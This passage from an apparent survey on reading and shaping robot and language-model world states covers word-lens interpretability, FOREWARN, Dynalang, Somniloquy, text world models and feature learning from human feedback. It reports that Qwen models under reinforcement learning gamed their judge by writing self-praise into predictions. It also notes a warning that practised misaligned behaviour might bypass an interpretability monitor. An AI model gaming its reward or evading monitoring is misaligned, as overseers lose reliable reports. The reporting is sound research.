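This small part matters a lot for some tasks. One experiment removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers, except for words the model was about to say. Even with the widest range of layers, the model did about as well as before at judging whether a text was positive or negative, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell to near zero. It also became much worse at analogies, translation,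 summaries and sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

The rest of the state can carry the same information separately. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, although anyone relying on the word list would have expected French. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width, which requires keeping track of their length, but numbers appeared in the list only when the researchers asked a question that required the count.

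Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic computations can bypass the word-linked part, and warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might too. A robot's grasping and steering are well practised, so a list of words might omit whatever controls those actions.

The lens is also limited to single-token entries, so the concept "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction meant to hijack an AI system) appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

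Anthropic published reactions from invited outsiders in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful access to it, but he expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that are not there. He sees it mainly as a source of hypotheses, while Gurnee and colleagues also suggest using it at scale to flag transcripts for review. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that the 25 active words overlap in meaning and probably represent far fewer separate ideas.

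### States without words

*J-Space* warns that a share of variance is not an amount of information, so we can't conclude that 90% of a language model's state has no words. Suppose a robot's state has two numbers. The first is its distance from the charger, spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres, and the second is 1 if the vase is broken and 0 if it is not, with equal probability. The second number accounts for only about 3% of the variance, although whether the vase is broken may be the only thing the owner wants to know.

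Whole sentences can also express more than single words. The autoencoders' descriptions cover things a word list can't, such as the format of a document or the role of the last word in a sentence. They explained 60–80% of the variance, though this figure is not strictly comparable with the 10% because the methods measure it differently. Even a 500-token description failed to explain at least a fifth of the variance in a vector that represents a single point in a text.

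Robots' states may be harder to translate into words than those of language models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that word-linked directions are so important in language models because these models can act only by producing tokens. People also act with their bodies, and they can picture a movement or the layout of a room without having words for it. If this explanation is right, a system that outputs motor commands has less reason to organise its states around words. For example, it may need to represent the exact angle at which a gripper should approach a handle, which people have no word for.

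### Describing a robot's imagined futures

Readers for robots are much less developed. *RxBrain* (2026) notes that recent robot models that predict future scenes together with actions do not naturally let people inspect those scenes in words. Wu, Tian and colleagues had earlier trained a reader for a frozen Dreamer model in *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025). It described what a robot arm's plans would lead to, and they used the descriptions to choose between the plans.

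The arm's existing policy could carry out each task in several ways but often picked the wrong one. For instance, it might put the arm's fingers inside a cup of water meant for a guest. The system, called FOREWARN, chooses a plan as follows.

1. The policy proposes 100 plans, which the system groups into six typical ones.
2. The world model predicts 64 future latent states for each plan, and the system keeps every fourth one.
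3. A single linear layer converts the 16 remaining states into the input format of Llama 3.2, a model that handles both images and text. They take the place of the images it would normally receive.
4. Llama describes each imagined future, for example "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
5. Llama then reads the six descriptions and picks the plan that best fits the user's instruction.

The researchers recorded 350 attempts per task, both successes and failures, and used 300 of them for training. They described by hand what happened in the recordings. Then they fine-tuned Llama and the linear layer to produce those descriptions from the predicted states, without changing the world model.

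The researchers marked the descriptions themselves and judged them correct 87% of the time for the cup and 75% for a bag of chips. Errors in prediction made little difference here, since the figures rose only to 92% and 77% when the reader received states computed from what really happened. When the researchers instead turned the predicted states into pictures and asked GPT-4o to describe them, it was right about a third of the time. GPT-4o had no training on these tasks, however, so the comparison does not prove that states are easier to read than pictures. Newer models would probably also describe the pictures better.

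Wu and colleagues then tested whether the arm did what the user wanted, in 20 trials per task. The three tasks were to pick up a cup, pick up the bag, and put a fork in a bowl. They also changed the instructions so that a different way of doing the task became the right one. In the new cup task, for example, the handle had oil on it, so the robot had to grasp the rim.

| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new instruction | Bag, new instruction | Fork, new instruction |
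|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Predicted states, described in words | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Predicted states, Llama chooses without describing them | 80% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Predicted states, classifier without words | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Descriptions without a world model | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

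On the original instructions, a simple classifier that labelled each imagined future a success or a failure did as well as the descriptions, so putting the states into words was unnecessary there. The classifier failed almost completely on new instructions, but that comparison is unfair because it never receives the instruction and so keeps choosing the handle. A fairer comparison is with the version in which Llama received both the instruction and the predicted states but chose a plan directly. That version did much worse on the new instructions than the one that described the states first. Descriptions seem to help by letting Llama apply its general knowledge about oily handles to the plan.

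Each decision took 3.7 seconds. The method can only choose among plans the policy proposes, and most of its failures came from the world model. In a separate breakdown, the world model predicted the future correctly in 80% of cases for the cup and 75% for the bag. When the prediction is wrong, even a perfect translation of it into words describes something that will not happen.

The descriptions also dealt mainly with where the gripper touched an object and whether the grasp succeeded, the topics the researchers had covered in the training examples. Nobody tested whether Llama could tell if the cup was full. The training examples also described what the robot did rather than what the world model predicted. Where the two differed, training rewarded Llama for guessing the real outcome, so its descriptions may partly correct the world model's predictions instead of reporting them.

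With more examples, the reader could learn more words, but only for things the states contain. Dreamer's states probably kept most of what was visible on the table, while MuZero's might contain much less for the same reader to describe.

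## The view that world models should be trained with language

A translator added after training cannot recover a distinction that a robot's states have lost, such as whether a vase is broken. Using language during training can change what the states contain.

Researchers have used language to train world models in four ways. They have given an agent words together with its camera images, trained its states to support a written description, used text to correct its predictions, and made the predicted state a piece of text. Language can also help select which features a state keeps, but then it works as a form of human feedback. An agent that learns from language doesn't necessarily describe anything in language, so some of these approaches make its states much more readable than others.

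### Words as observations

People tell a household robot many things that are not instructions, such as "I put the bowls away." The right response depends on the task. A robot cleaning up can move on to something else, while a robot serving dinner has to get the bowls out again. Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World with Language*, therefore trained an agent to use such sentences to make predictions instead of turning them directly into actions. After hearing that the bowls were put away, the agent should expect to see them when it opens the cupboard.

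Their agent, Dynalang, is a version of Dreamer with an extra input. At each time step it receives one image xₜ and one token lₜ, so a sentence of ten tokens arrives over ten steps while the agent keeps moving. The encoder combines both with the memory:

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ, lₜ).

The decoder reconstructs both the image and the token, and the predictor learns to forecast the next z, which now also carries information about words. The words don't have to refer to anything in view. If the agent receives "the book is in the bedroom" and sees the book there much later, connecting the two still lowers its prediction loss.

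In a simulated house, Dynalang attempted 38 tasks, such as finding objects and opening rubbish bins. It scored higher when it also received hints about where things were, how a bin opened or when it was going the wrong way. A comparison agent that chose actions directly from words and images did worse as the language became more varied. Each result comes from only two training runs.

Training a world model with language makes it only slightly more readable. After Dynalang had seen plates on a kitchen counter, it completed "the plates are in the" with "kitchen", but it was only predicting what someone would say next. As Barker and Leonetti point out, Dynalang learns from instructions, rules and hints, not descriptions of its own states, so it cannot put its plan into words. If nobody in the house talks about the vase, nothing trains the model to predict the word "vase", even when its state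 records that the vase is about to fall.

One experiment came closer to a description. Lin and colleagues let the agent output a token at each step and rewarded it for answering questions such as "what color is the ball?" It learned to walk over to the ball, look at it and answer. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, it learned this only when they also pushed its choice of words towards those its world model predicted. All the questions were about the colours of objects in one small room, and an owner would have to train the agent to answer every other kind.

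Words in the input may still affect what the state records. If people often warn the robot about broken glass after an accident, a state that records the accident makes those warnings easier to predict. The owner would need a separate tool to read that record.

### Training a translator with the world model

Barker and Leonetti's system, Somniloquy (the word means sleep-talking), adds a translator to Dreamer and trains the two together so that the states can be translated into language.

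1. While the agent acts in a simulator, the system stores the simulator's true states along with the images and rewards.
2. The world model computes a sequence of latent states ŝ₀, …, ŝ_M₋₁ from the stored images.
3. A narrator, which is a program with hand-written rules, turns the matching true states into a text about what the agent did and what changed.
4. The translator reads the latent states and tries to predict the narrator's text word by word. It is a transformer of the kind used to translate between human languages.

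The translation loss is

L_trans = −Σₙ log p(lₙ | l₁, …, lₙ₋₁, ŝ₀, …, ŝ_M₋₁),

where lₙ is the narrator's nth word. It is low when the translator gives high probability to the words the narrator used. The full loss is L + βL_trans, where L is Dreamer's usual loss. Barker and Leonetti set β to 10, which made the translation loss about as large as the reconstruction loss.

They then had to choose whether to let the translation loss affect the world model. If they let it, training changes the latent states to make them easier to translate. If they block it, only the translator learns from the text, and the states are the same as Dreamer would have learned without the text.

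Training the world model on the translator's loss should solve the vase problem, at least for facts the narrator mentions. Suppose the narrator reports whether the vase is broken. If the model uses the same state for an intact vase and a broken one, the translator has to guess, which raises the loss. Training therefore pushes the model to use separate states, even if the vase never affects the reward.

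The experiments were not a hard test of this advantage. Translations were about equally good whether or not the language training affected the states, which suggests that Dreamer's states already held most of what the narrators described. This is plausible because Dreamer learns to reconstruct its images. The difference could be larger for a model like MuZero, which does not, but nobody seems to have tried Somniloquy on such a model.

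### How good the translations were

There is no known correct description of a latent state to check a translation against, so Barker and Leonetti translated a plan of 16 imagined steps, let the agent carry it out, and compared the translation with the narrator's account of what happened. They did this in two simulators without randomness, Crafter (a simplified two-dimensional *Minecraft*) and AI2-THOR (a realistic three-dimensional home). In AI2-THOR, the agent worked in a kitchen and earned rewards for picking up objects it had not picked up before.

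Across five training runs, the translations matched the narrator closely in Crafter from early in training, while the states and the agent's behaviour were still changing. The match in AI2-THOR was also good, but less close and less steady. The translator was trained only on states computed from real images, whereas a plan consists of imagined states. The results therefore also suggest that the states remained readable after 16 steps of prediction.

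Shaping the states made no significant difference to the agent's rewards in Crafter. In AI2-THOR, the agent with shaped states appeared to earn higher rewards, and more consistently. Barker and Leonetti suggest that information from the descriptions improved the states. However, the narrator works from the simulator's true states, which ordinary Dreamer never receives. Labels containing the same facts might have helped as much as the sentences did.

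The measure of agreement was BLEU-4, a standard score for machine translation. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many sequences of one to four words the translation shares with the reference. It does not account for which words matter. Take the reference "the robot puts the empty glass on the table". Replacing "puts" with "places" gives a score of 0.66, and replacing "empty" with "full" gives 0.60. The scores are close, although only the second change could lead to a spill. A narrator with fixed rules rarely uses synonyms, which makes low scores more informative here, but a high average can still hide a few serious mistakes.

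A low score also doesn't show whether the world model or the translator made the error. If the translation is that the robot will pick up the mug and it picks up the plate, the world model may have predicted the mug, or it may have predicted the plate and the translator got it wrong. Barker and Leonetti list this as a main limitation. The source of the error may not matter much to an owner who only wants to know what will happen, but it matters to anyone trying to correct the robot. Training a model to be easy to translate doesn't by itself make the translations match its states.

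### Translating an uncertain future

If the world is random, even a perfect translation of one plan may not come true. Barker and Leonetti tested this in a grid world with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random. They generated 30 plans from the same starting state, translated each one, and counted how often each destination came up. They then measured the total variation distance between these frequencies q and the true probabilities p:

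TVD = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|, summed over all destinations i.

If two destinations are equally likely and the translations name one of them 60% of the time, the distance is 0.1. With only 30 samples, even a perfect system would average about 0.07 for such a teleporter by chance. The researchers said the translations reproduced the true probabilities "somewhat accurately", but could not tell whether the remaining error came from the world model or the translator.

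The method is useful beyond teleporters, because thirty translated plans can show a probability that a single sentence leaves out. If the model gives a glass an 80% chance of staying upright, about six of the thirty plans should end with a spill. The owner would then need a summary, because reading all the plans would take too long.

### Turning a sentence into a reward

Because Somniloquy can say what an imagined future contains, it can also check whether that future contains what someone asked for. Barker and Leonetti turned this into a reward function. For a goal g written in words,

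R(ŝₜ) = 1 if the translation of ŝ₀, …, ŝₜ contains g and the translation of ŝ₀, …, ŝₜ₋₁ does not, and 0 otherwise.

The reward therefore goes to the moment when the goal is first reached. A translation "contains" the goal if the goal's words literally appear in it. This check would give a false match if a narrator could write "the robot did not go to the red key", since that sentence contains "go to the red key". The designers prevent this by controlling what the narrator can write.

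They tried the reward in BabyAI, a grid world for testing agents that follow instructions. The world model first learned from 50,000 steps of random movement without rewards. They then froze it and trained four policies inside it, one each for going to the red key, the blue ball, the green ball and the purple box. After 100 updates, all four policies succeeded every time in the real grid world. They learned about as fast as with a reward model trained on the correct answers. When the reward instead went to the last state of the whole plan, learning inside the model was slower, because states after the goal got credit for reaching it.

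This lets the owner act on a description. Someone who reads that the robot will carry red wine across the new carpet could ask for a route through the hallway, and the robot could practise it in imagination. However, the policy is trained to reach states that the translator describes in the right words, and with enough training it might find states that the translator describes wrongly. This did not happen with four simple goals in a fixed room.

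### What the narrator restricts

Somniloquy's translator can use only the words its narrator can produce. The designers can choose the level of detail, but they have to decide in advance what the owner will want to know, which is also a weakness of probes.

The narrator also needs the true state of the world, which is available in a simulator but not in a real house. Developers can work around this by training a robot in simulation and removing the narrator before the robot enters a home. Barker and Leonetti suggest that people or a model that handles both images and text could write the descriptions instead, but their experiments used only rule-based narrators. If the narrator reports information the agent lacks, such as what is in a closed drawer, the translator learns to guess, and its sentences do not mark which parts are guesses.

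### Correcting a world model in words

Suppose someone has just mopped the floor. The owner could let the robot find out by slipping, or correct its behaviour separately for every task. A quicker way is to tell its world model. All of the robot's policies depend on that model, so one sentence about the slippery floor could make it more careful with everything it carries. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Guided World Models*, built models for this purpose. They predict

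p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | history, ℓ),

where ℓ is a text about how the environment works. A different text produces different predictions without any retraining.

The researchers tested this in Messenger, a game played on a 10 × 10 grid. The player must collect a message from one character and deliver it to another while avoiding an enemy. A manual describes each character in one sentence, for instance that the plane fleeing from the player has the message. The world model learned from about 100,000 recorded games and their manuals.

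In the hardest test, three characters appeared together for the first time, and each had a role or a way of moving that it had never had in training. For example, a mage that had always chased the player might now run away. A model that ignores the manual will still predict that the mage will chase the player.

An ordinary transformer used the manual well in some training runs but did little better than a model without text in others. Zhang and colleagues got better results with a model built to first find the sentence about each character and then attach the other words in that sentence to that character. In the hardest test, the average error in the predicted distance between the player and a character fell from 3.00 without text to 1.68 with the ordinary transformer and 1.29 with the new design. A version that received perfectly interpreted manuals reached 0.92.

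They then simulated an agent that presents its plans for review. The agent faces a new game with an untrained policy and may not practice in the real game. It plays the game inside its world model, shows the imagined game to an expert, and learns from the expert's corrections. The manual stands in for a person explaining how the game works. The table gives the agent's average score in the real games after this training, first with a world model that lacked the manual and then with one that had it. The agent earns 1.5 points for a win and loses 1 for running into the enemy.

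| Expert's feedback | New groups of characters | New roles or movements | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action at each point of the plan | 0.75 → 1.01 | −0.41 → 0.96 | −0.21 → 0.62 |
| Whole plans by a strong expert | 0.77 → 1.18 | −0.42 → 0.75 | −0.30 → 0.44 |
| Whole plans by a weaker expert | 0.71 → 0.98 | −0.35 → 0.29 | −0.33 → 0.13 |

The manual helped in every setting, most of all where old habits were misleading. But the supervisor was a computer program, and the manual was correct, complete and available from the start. Nobody looked at a plan, noticed a mistake and worked out which sentence would fix it, as an owner would have to do.

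Language aside, the plans were also easy to inspect because each state was a grid that listed every character and its position. If a robot planned in unlabelled vectors, people would need a way to translate them before they could review its plan.

With this approach, people can change the model with a predictable effect, which is one of the four senses of understanding. The owner can say that the floor is slippery and check whether the robot now plans to move more slowly. For this to work, a sentence must change only the part of the model it is about. The ordinary transformer's uneven results show that giving a model text does not guarantee this, even in a game with three characters.

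### Predicted states written as text

A text world model needs no translator because its predictions are already in words. Given a description of the situation and an action, a language model writes a description of what happens next.

In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) built a game-playing agent on this principle. Before each move, a language model describes in sentences what every possible action would lead to. After every five games, the model rewrites a rulebook, which starts empty, and a collection of strategy advice. The model itself is also trained on wins and losses. The agent reached success rates of 54% in Minesweeper on a small board, 84% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake, where the player has to cross a grid without falling into holes.

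The rulebook influenced the agent's play. Without it, the agent hardly improved at Minesweeper, and it soon stopped improving if it wrote the rulebook once and never revised it. Wang and colleagues also froze the network of an agent trained on Minesweeper, so that only its written rules and advice could change, and the agent still learned Frozen Lake. Few probes come with such direct evidence that the system uses the information they detect.

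Anyone who knows Minesweeper can also check the rulebook for mistakes. The published version includes the rule that a winning board has no hidden squares left, which is wrong because the mines stay hidden. Another line gives the correct condition. In a published example of its reasoning, the agent correctly predicts a win with three mines still hidden. The rulebook and the example may come from different stages of training, but they show that a readable rule need not be the one that determines a prediction.

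Wang and colleagues report how often the agent won, but not how often its predicted states were right. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of predictions in five text environments, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the real next state and reward exactly. They compared large language models that saw three examples with much smaller models trained on tens of thousands of recordings.

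| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Consistency over whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | not measured |

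For the last column, agents completed tasks inside the trained model, and the researchers then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The figure is the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' normal success rate, averaged over seven agents.

The household result is impressive, but the model had a full description of the starting state, which can include what is inside closed drawers. A robot entering a real kitchen would not have that description. The scores for text adventures are probably too low, since two differently worded sentences can describe the same state.

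If mistakes were independent, 98.6% accuracy per step would leave only about half of 50-step rollouts free of mistakes. The consistency of 0.91 suggests that most mistakes did not prevent the agents from completing their tasks. An owner may care about exactly those mistakes, because a robot can break a vase and still finish cleaning the room. *MemWM* (2026) proposes a measure that checks whether predicted text preserves the facts that matter for behaviour. This improves on exact matching, but someone still has to decide which facts matter.

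### Larger text world models

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) extends the approach to seven kinds of computer environment, including command lines, web search and phone apps. The models learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions. A language model judged their predictions against what the real environments returned. The larger Qwen model scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 before this training. GPT-5.4, the best of 14 comparison models, scored 58.3. The Qwen model did best on software engineering (68.5) and worst on web search (37.8), since search results depend on facts that no model can work out from the query.

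The judges gave the highest marks for format and consistency and the lowest for factual accuracy. Wrong predictions therefore tend to look right and are harder for a reader to catch. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, reports that language models without special training have particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that happen in the environment on their own. A pot that boils over while the robot is in another room would be such a change.

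Training can also distort written states towards whatever it rewards, even though they are readable by design. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen models began to praise their own output in the predicted states, for example by writing that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". This raised their scores from the judge without making the predictions more accurate. The Qwen Team countered it by checking correctness automatically and separating the prediction more strictly from the rest of the output.

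In another experiment, the Qwen Team checked the predictions a smaller model wrote while reasoning through command-line tasks. After the model was trained to predict environments, 78.3% of these predictions were right, up from 69.9% before. Someone reading them would still be misled about one time in five, and would learn nothing about the steps where the model wrote no prediction.

### What the text omits

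Written states leave out much of what a robot needs. A description that gave exact distances would still need the angle of the gripper, the force on each finger and how slippery the glass is. Words are a poor format for quantities that change many times a second. By contrast, one of V-JEPA 2's latent states written out in full would fill hundreds of pages that nobody could interpret.

Text leaves out some information even for tasks on a computer. For phones, browsers and desktops, *Qwen-AgentWorld* replaces the screen with a text outline of its buttons, menus and other elements, so it does not represent what the screen looks like. On these tasks it came fifth, behind models that had also been trained on images.

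There is also evidence that text alone is a weak way to track a changing situation. *ReSeeding Latent States for Sequential Language Understanding* (2025) describes a language model that receives an extra vector before it writes its output. The vector is trained to match the true state of the environment, but it consists of the kind of unlabelled numbers that text world models were supposed to replace. With the vector, the model handled sequences longer than those in its training data much better than a text-only version did.

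The network that writes the text is as hard to interpret as any other. It computes each sentence from thousands of activations, and the sentence does not show why the model predicts one outcome rather than another. To find out, researchers would need the tools they use on other language models, such as activation oracles or the Jacobian lens.

Most text world models also receive the whole history of the interaction, not just the latest description. If the vase broke ten steps ago, the model can predict shards on the floor even though the current text no longer mentions them. The text is then only part of the state, so the owner can't learn everything the next prediction depends on by reading it. Designers could prevent this by giving the model only the latest description and the chosen action, but the description would then have to include everything the model needs, even details that are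 hard to put into words.

A household robot could use written states to plan and leave the movements to a controller that works with numbers. Its owner could read that the robot will carry a glass of wine through the hallway, but not how firmly it will hold the glass.

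## The view that human feedback should decide what a state represents

Somniloquy's designers decide which facts a robot's states should keep, because they write the narrator. Other researchers would leave more of that decision to the people who use the robot. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and its owner pushes the arm aside. If the robot represents only the cup's angle and its height above the desk, it cannot connect the push with the laptop. It may conclude that the owner wants the cup higher or lower, and further pushes will confuse it more.

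In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) treat the mismatch between human and robot features as a general problem. People judge behaviour by the features they care about, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop, while a robot interprets their feedback through its own features. If the two sets differ, the robot can learn the wrong goal even from good feedback. The researchers think it is unreasonable to assume the features will match naturally, so they want robots to learn people's features explicitly, before or while learning what people want.

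### A definition of alignment

The robot and the person observe the same situation differently. Let o_R and o_H be what each has observed so far, and let φ_R(o_R) and φ_H(o_H) be the lists of numbers in which each summarises it. Bobu and colleagues define the alignment of the two representations as

−min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R).

The sum runs over all situations. F is a matrix, so the first term is the error of the best linear probe that reads the person's features off the robot's state. The second term charges λ for every number in that state. The formula comes from four criteria:

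- The state should capture everything that matters to the person. If a cleaning robot's state records only the dust it has collected, it can score well by dumping the dust and sweeping it up again.
- It should leave out irrelevant details, because the robot may mistake a coincidence for something the person wants.
- Teaching it should take little effort. This is why F has to be linear, since fitting a complicated function would take far more labels.
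- People should be able to understand it. The formula has no term for this, because the researchers think it comes almost for free. Once the robot knows F, it can show people situations labelled with its own translation.

Suppose the owner cares about the cup's height h above the desk and its distance l from the laptop. A state that holds only h has a large error. One that holds h, l and the wallpaper has no error but a penalty of 3λ. A state that holds h and l also has no error, and its penalty is 2λ. The same is true of a state that holds h + l and h − l, because F can recover h and l from them. A perfectly aligned state may therefore contain no number that a person would name. People need F to understand such a state, and somebody has to provide the labels to fit F.

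Penalising every extra number also suits a state used only to judge behaviour. A world model's state must support prediction too, and how slippery the cup is affects what will happen even if the owner never thinks about it. Human features are probably more useful as an addition to a world model's state than as a replacement for it.

### Feature traces

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) teaches a feature by asking people for movements. The more obvious method is to ask them to rate states, for instance how close the cup is to the laptop on a scale from 0 to 1, but this would take a great many ratings, and people are bad at giving precise ones.

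1. When the owner pushes the arm, the robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If a much smaller push would have changed those features by the same amount, the owner probably had something else in mind.
2. If the features explain the push badly, the robot asks for feature traces. The owner moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. The owner repeats this in several directions.
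3. A small network φ learns the feature. Of any two states on a trace, the earlier one, s, should get a higher value than the later one, s′. The network minimises the sum of −log P(s > s′) over all such pairs, where

   P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

A second term encourages equal values at the starts of all traces and equal values at their ends. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the original push to work out the right weight.

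One trace provides many comparisons. The average trace had 39 states, which makes 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 that link the first states of different traces or their last states.

An expert taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. The learned features closely resembled the intended ones, except for the most complex, which penalised passing between two objects. The robot received the positions of its joints and of the objects as numbers, not images. Even so, the researchers had to train on either positions or orientations, because the network picked up accidental correlations when given both. In three tasks, the robot then learned rewards closer to the true ones than those it learned from full demonstrations.

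Twelve people without experience of the method then taught three features to a simulated arm, giving ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. All twelve people had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study does not show that an owner could work out which feature is missing. It would also be hard to give a trace for something as abstract as comfort.

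In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of the work, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) let people teach every feature from scratch. The rewards learned this way were usually better than those learned from demonstrations alone, but the advantage was less clear when novices taught the features.

Each feature learned in this way has a name, because the person chose what to teach. But the name's accuracy depends on the traces. If every trace that moves away from the laptop also moves towards the window, the network may learn the distance to the window instead.

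### Similarity queries

People can't always break down what they care about into separate features. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore shows them three robot movements and asks which two are most alike. Two movements that keep a cup low and away from a laptop should count as alike even if their paths look different.

If someone picks A and B over C, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α, 0),

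where d(A, B) = ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖² is the squared distance between the two movements in the learned space. The loss reaches zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by a margin of at least α.

The researchers first used simulated people who judged an arm's movements by four features. With 100 queries, the learned space predicted preferences hardly better than a random network did, but with 1,000 it predicted them better than every alternative they tried.

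They then asked ten people 100 queries each and trained one space on all the answers. This time there were two features, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. A linear probe predicted these features about twice as accurately from the learned space as from a random network. The space also helped predict which movements people preferred, but the benefit was much smaller than in simulation. The space worked about as well for a person whose answers they had left out of the training.

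### What a similarity answer can fix

The loss depends on the learned space only through distances. Let Q be any rotation or reflection. Then

‖Qφ(A) − Qφ(B)‖² = ‖Q(φ(A) − φ(B))‖² = ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖².

The rotated space has exactly the same loss, so no number of similarity queries can determine which version is right. Take three movements with these average heights and laptop distances in centimetres:

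| Movement | Height h | Laptop distance l | (h + l)/√2 | (h − l)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 35.4 | −21.2 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 42.4 | −28.3 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 56.6 | 0 |

In both pairs of coordinates, the squared distance is 100 between A and B, 900 between A and C, and 1,000 between B and C. A person's judgment that A and B are alike therefore fits both versions equally well. But in the rotated version, raising the arm changes both numbers, so neither is a height or a distance from the laptop.

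People's answers about which runs are similar can determine which differences count and roughly how much. This could solve the problem of the vase, which bisimulation and value equivalence both ignore. If the owner says that a run in which the vase breaks is unlike two runs in which it survives, training pushes the representation of the first run away from those of the other two, even if the vase never affects the reward. But the difference may be spread over every number in the state.

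To find a direction that represents "vase broken", somebody has to provide another kind of information. If the space has k numbers and the feature is a linear function of them, k + 1 accurately labelled examples will do, provided they are varied enough. Feature traces could also provide this information.

Bobu and colleagues themselves used labels to check what their space contained. Their probe was linear, so it would have scored the same on any rotation of the space. The space was slightly more useful for people whose assigned preferences involved both features than for the others, which the researchers took as a hint that the space had entangled the two.

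### Why preferences are not enough

The usual form of human feedback is a choice between two outcomes. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call this a very limited way to give feedback. The standard formula looks like the one for feature traces,

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

but R is the reward, not a feature. If the researchers freeze the robot's state and train only R, people's choices leave the state untouched.

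Even if training can change the state, choices only encourage it to keep distinctions that change the reward. Suppose the owner wants the cup low and far from the laptop today, so R = l − h. A state containing only the number l − h predicts every choice correctly, but it cannot distinguish a cup at h = 10 and l = 40 from one at h = 20 and l = 50. If the table is covered with hot food tomorrow and the owner wants the cup high, the robot cannot learn this new preference from its state, because the state no longer contains the height.

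In the *SIRL* experiments with simulated people, a random network was often a better starting point than one trained on preferences. The researchers suspect that the preference-trained networks had learned features that merely correlated with the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) puts traces and similarity queries in a separate class for this reason. Both improve the representation, but the robot still needs other feedback to learn what people want.

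### Letting a language model choose the features

Much of what people care about is common knowledge, so a language model may be able to propose it. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) build a state for each instruction in three steps.

1. The system turns the camera image into a list of objects, with their colours and positions.
2. GPT-4 reads the instruction and decides which kinds of object and which colours are relevant.
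3. The system blanks out everything else in the image.

A policy π then learns from demonstrations by minimising the average of ‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖². Here f(s, ℓ) is the image s with parts blanked out according to instruction ℓ, and a is the demonstrated action. The policy does not take the instruction itself as input.

The researchers tested this on a simulated table with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. Some instructions, such as fetching "something to drink water out of", fit so many objects that listing them all by hand is tedious. Eighteen people selected the relevant features, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting GPT-4's list. Correcting the list took much less time. Policies trained on GPT-4's lists did about as well as those trained on people's lists, and needed fewer demonstrations than policies that learned from the full image.

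A real four-legged robot called Spot also learned to bring fruit and to throw away a drink from one demonstration of each task. It usually succeeded with new objects too, and most failures came from bad descriptions of what was in the picture.

This state is easy to read because anyone can look at the image and see what is left. But the language model chooses what to keep based on the instruction, not on everything the owner values. If the instruction is "bring me a fruit", a vase next to the apple may vanish from the image, so the arm could knock it over. In the tests with obstacles, the instruction included what to avoid. A person checking the list could add the vase. The policy could also receive the original image alongside the blanked one, which worked well in the tests, but then people could no longer tell from the blanked image what the policy relies on.

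The method also needs features that software can outline in an image and that people can name. Peng and colleagues give relative position as an example of a feature that is hard to handle. *CIVIL* (2025) lets people point out what matters with physical markers as well as words, and the robot needs neither once it has learned the task. Later work on adapting robots to what people want includes *GIFT* (2026), which is about generalising a person's intent to new situations, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026).

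### Corrections that teach new concepts

Choosing concepts from a list cannot add new ones. *InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lets a robot learn new concepts from a person's remarks, for instance that it can't lift a plate because the plate is too big for its gripper. Each concept is a predicate, a yes-or-no question about objects, which the robot stores as a short Python program.

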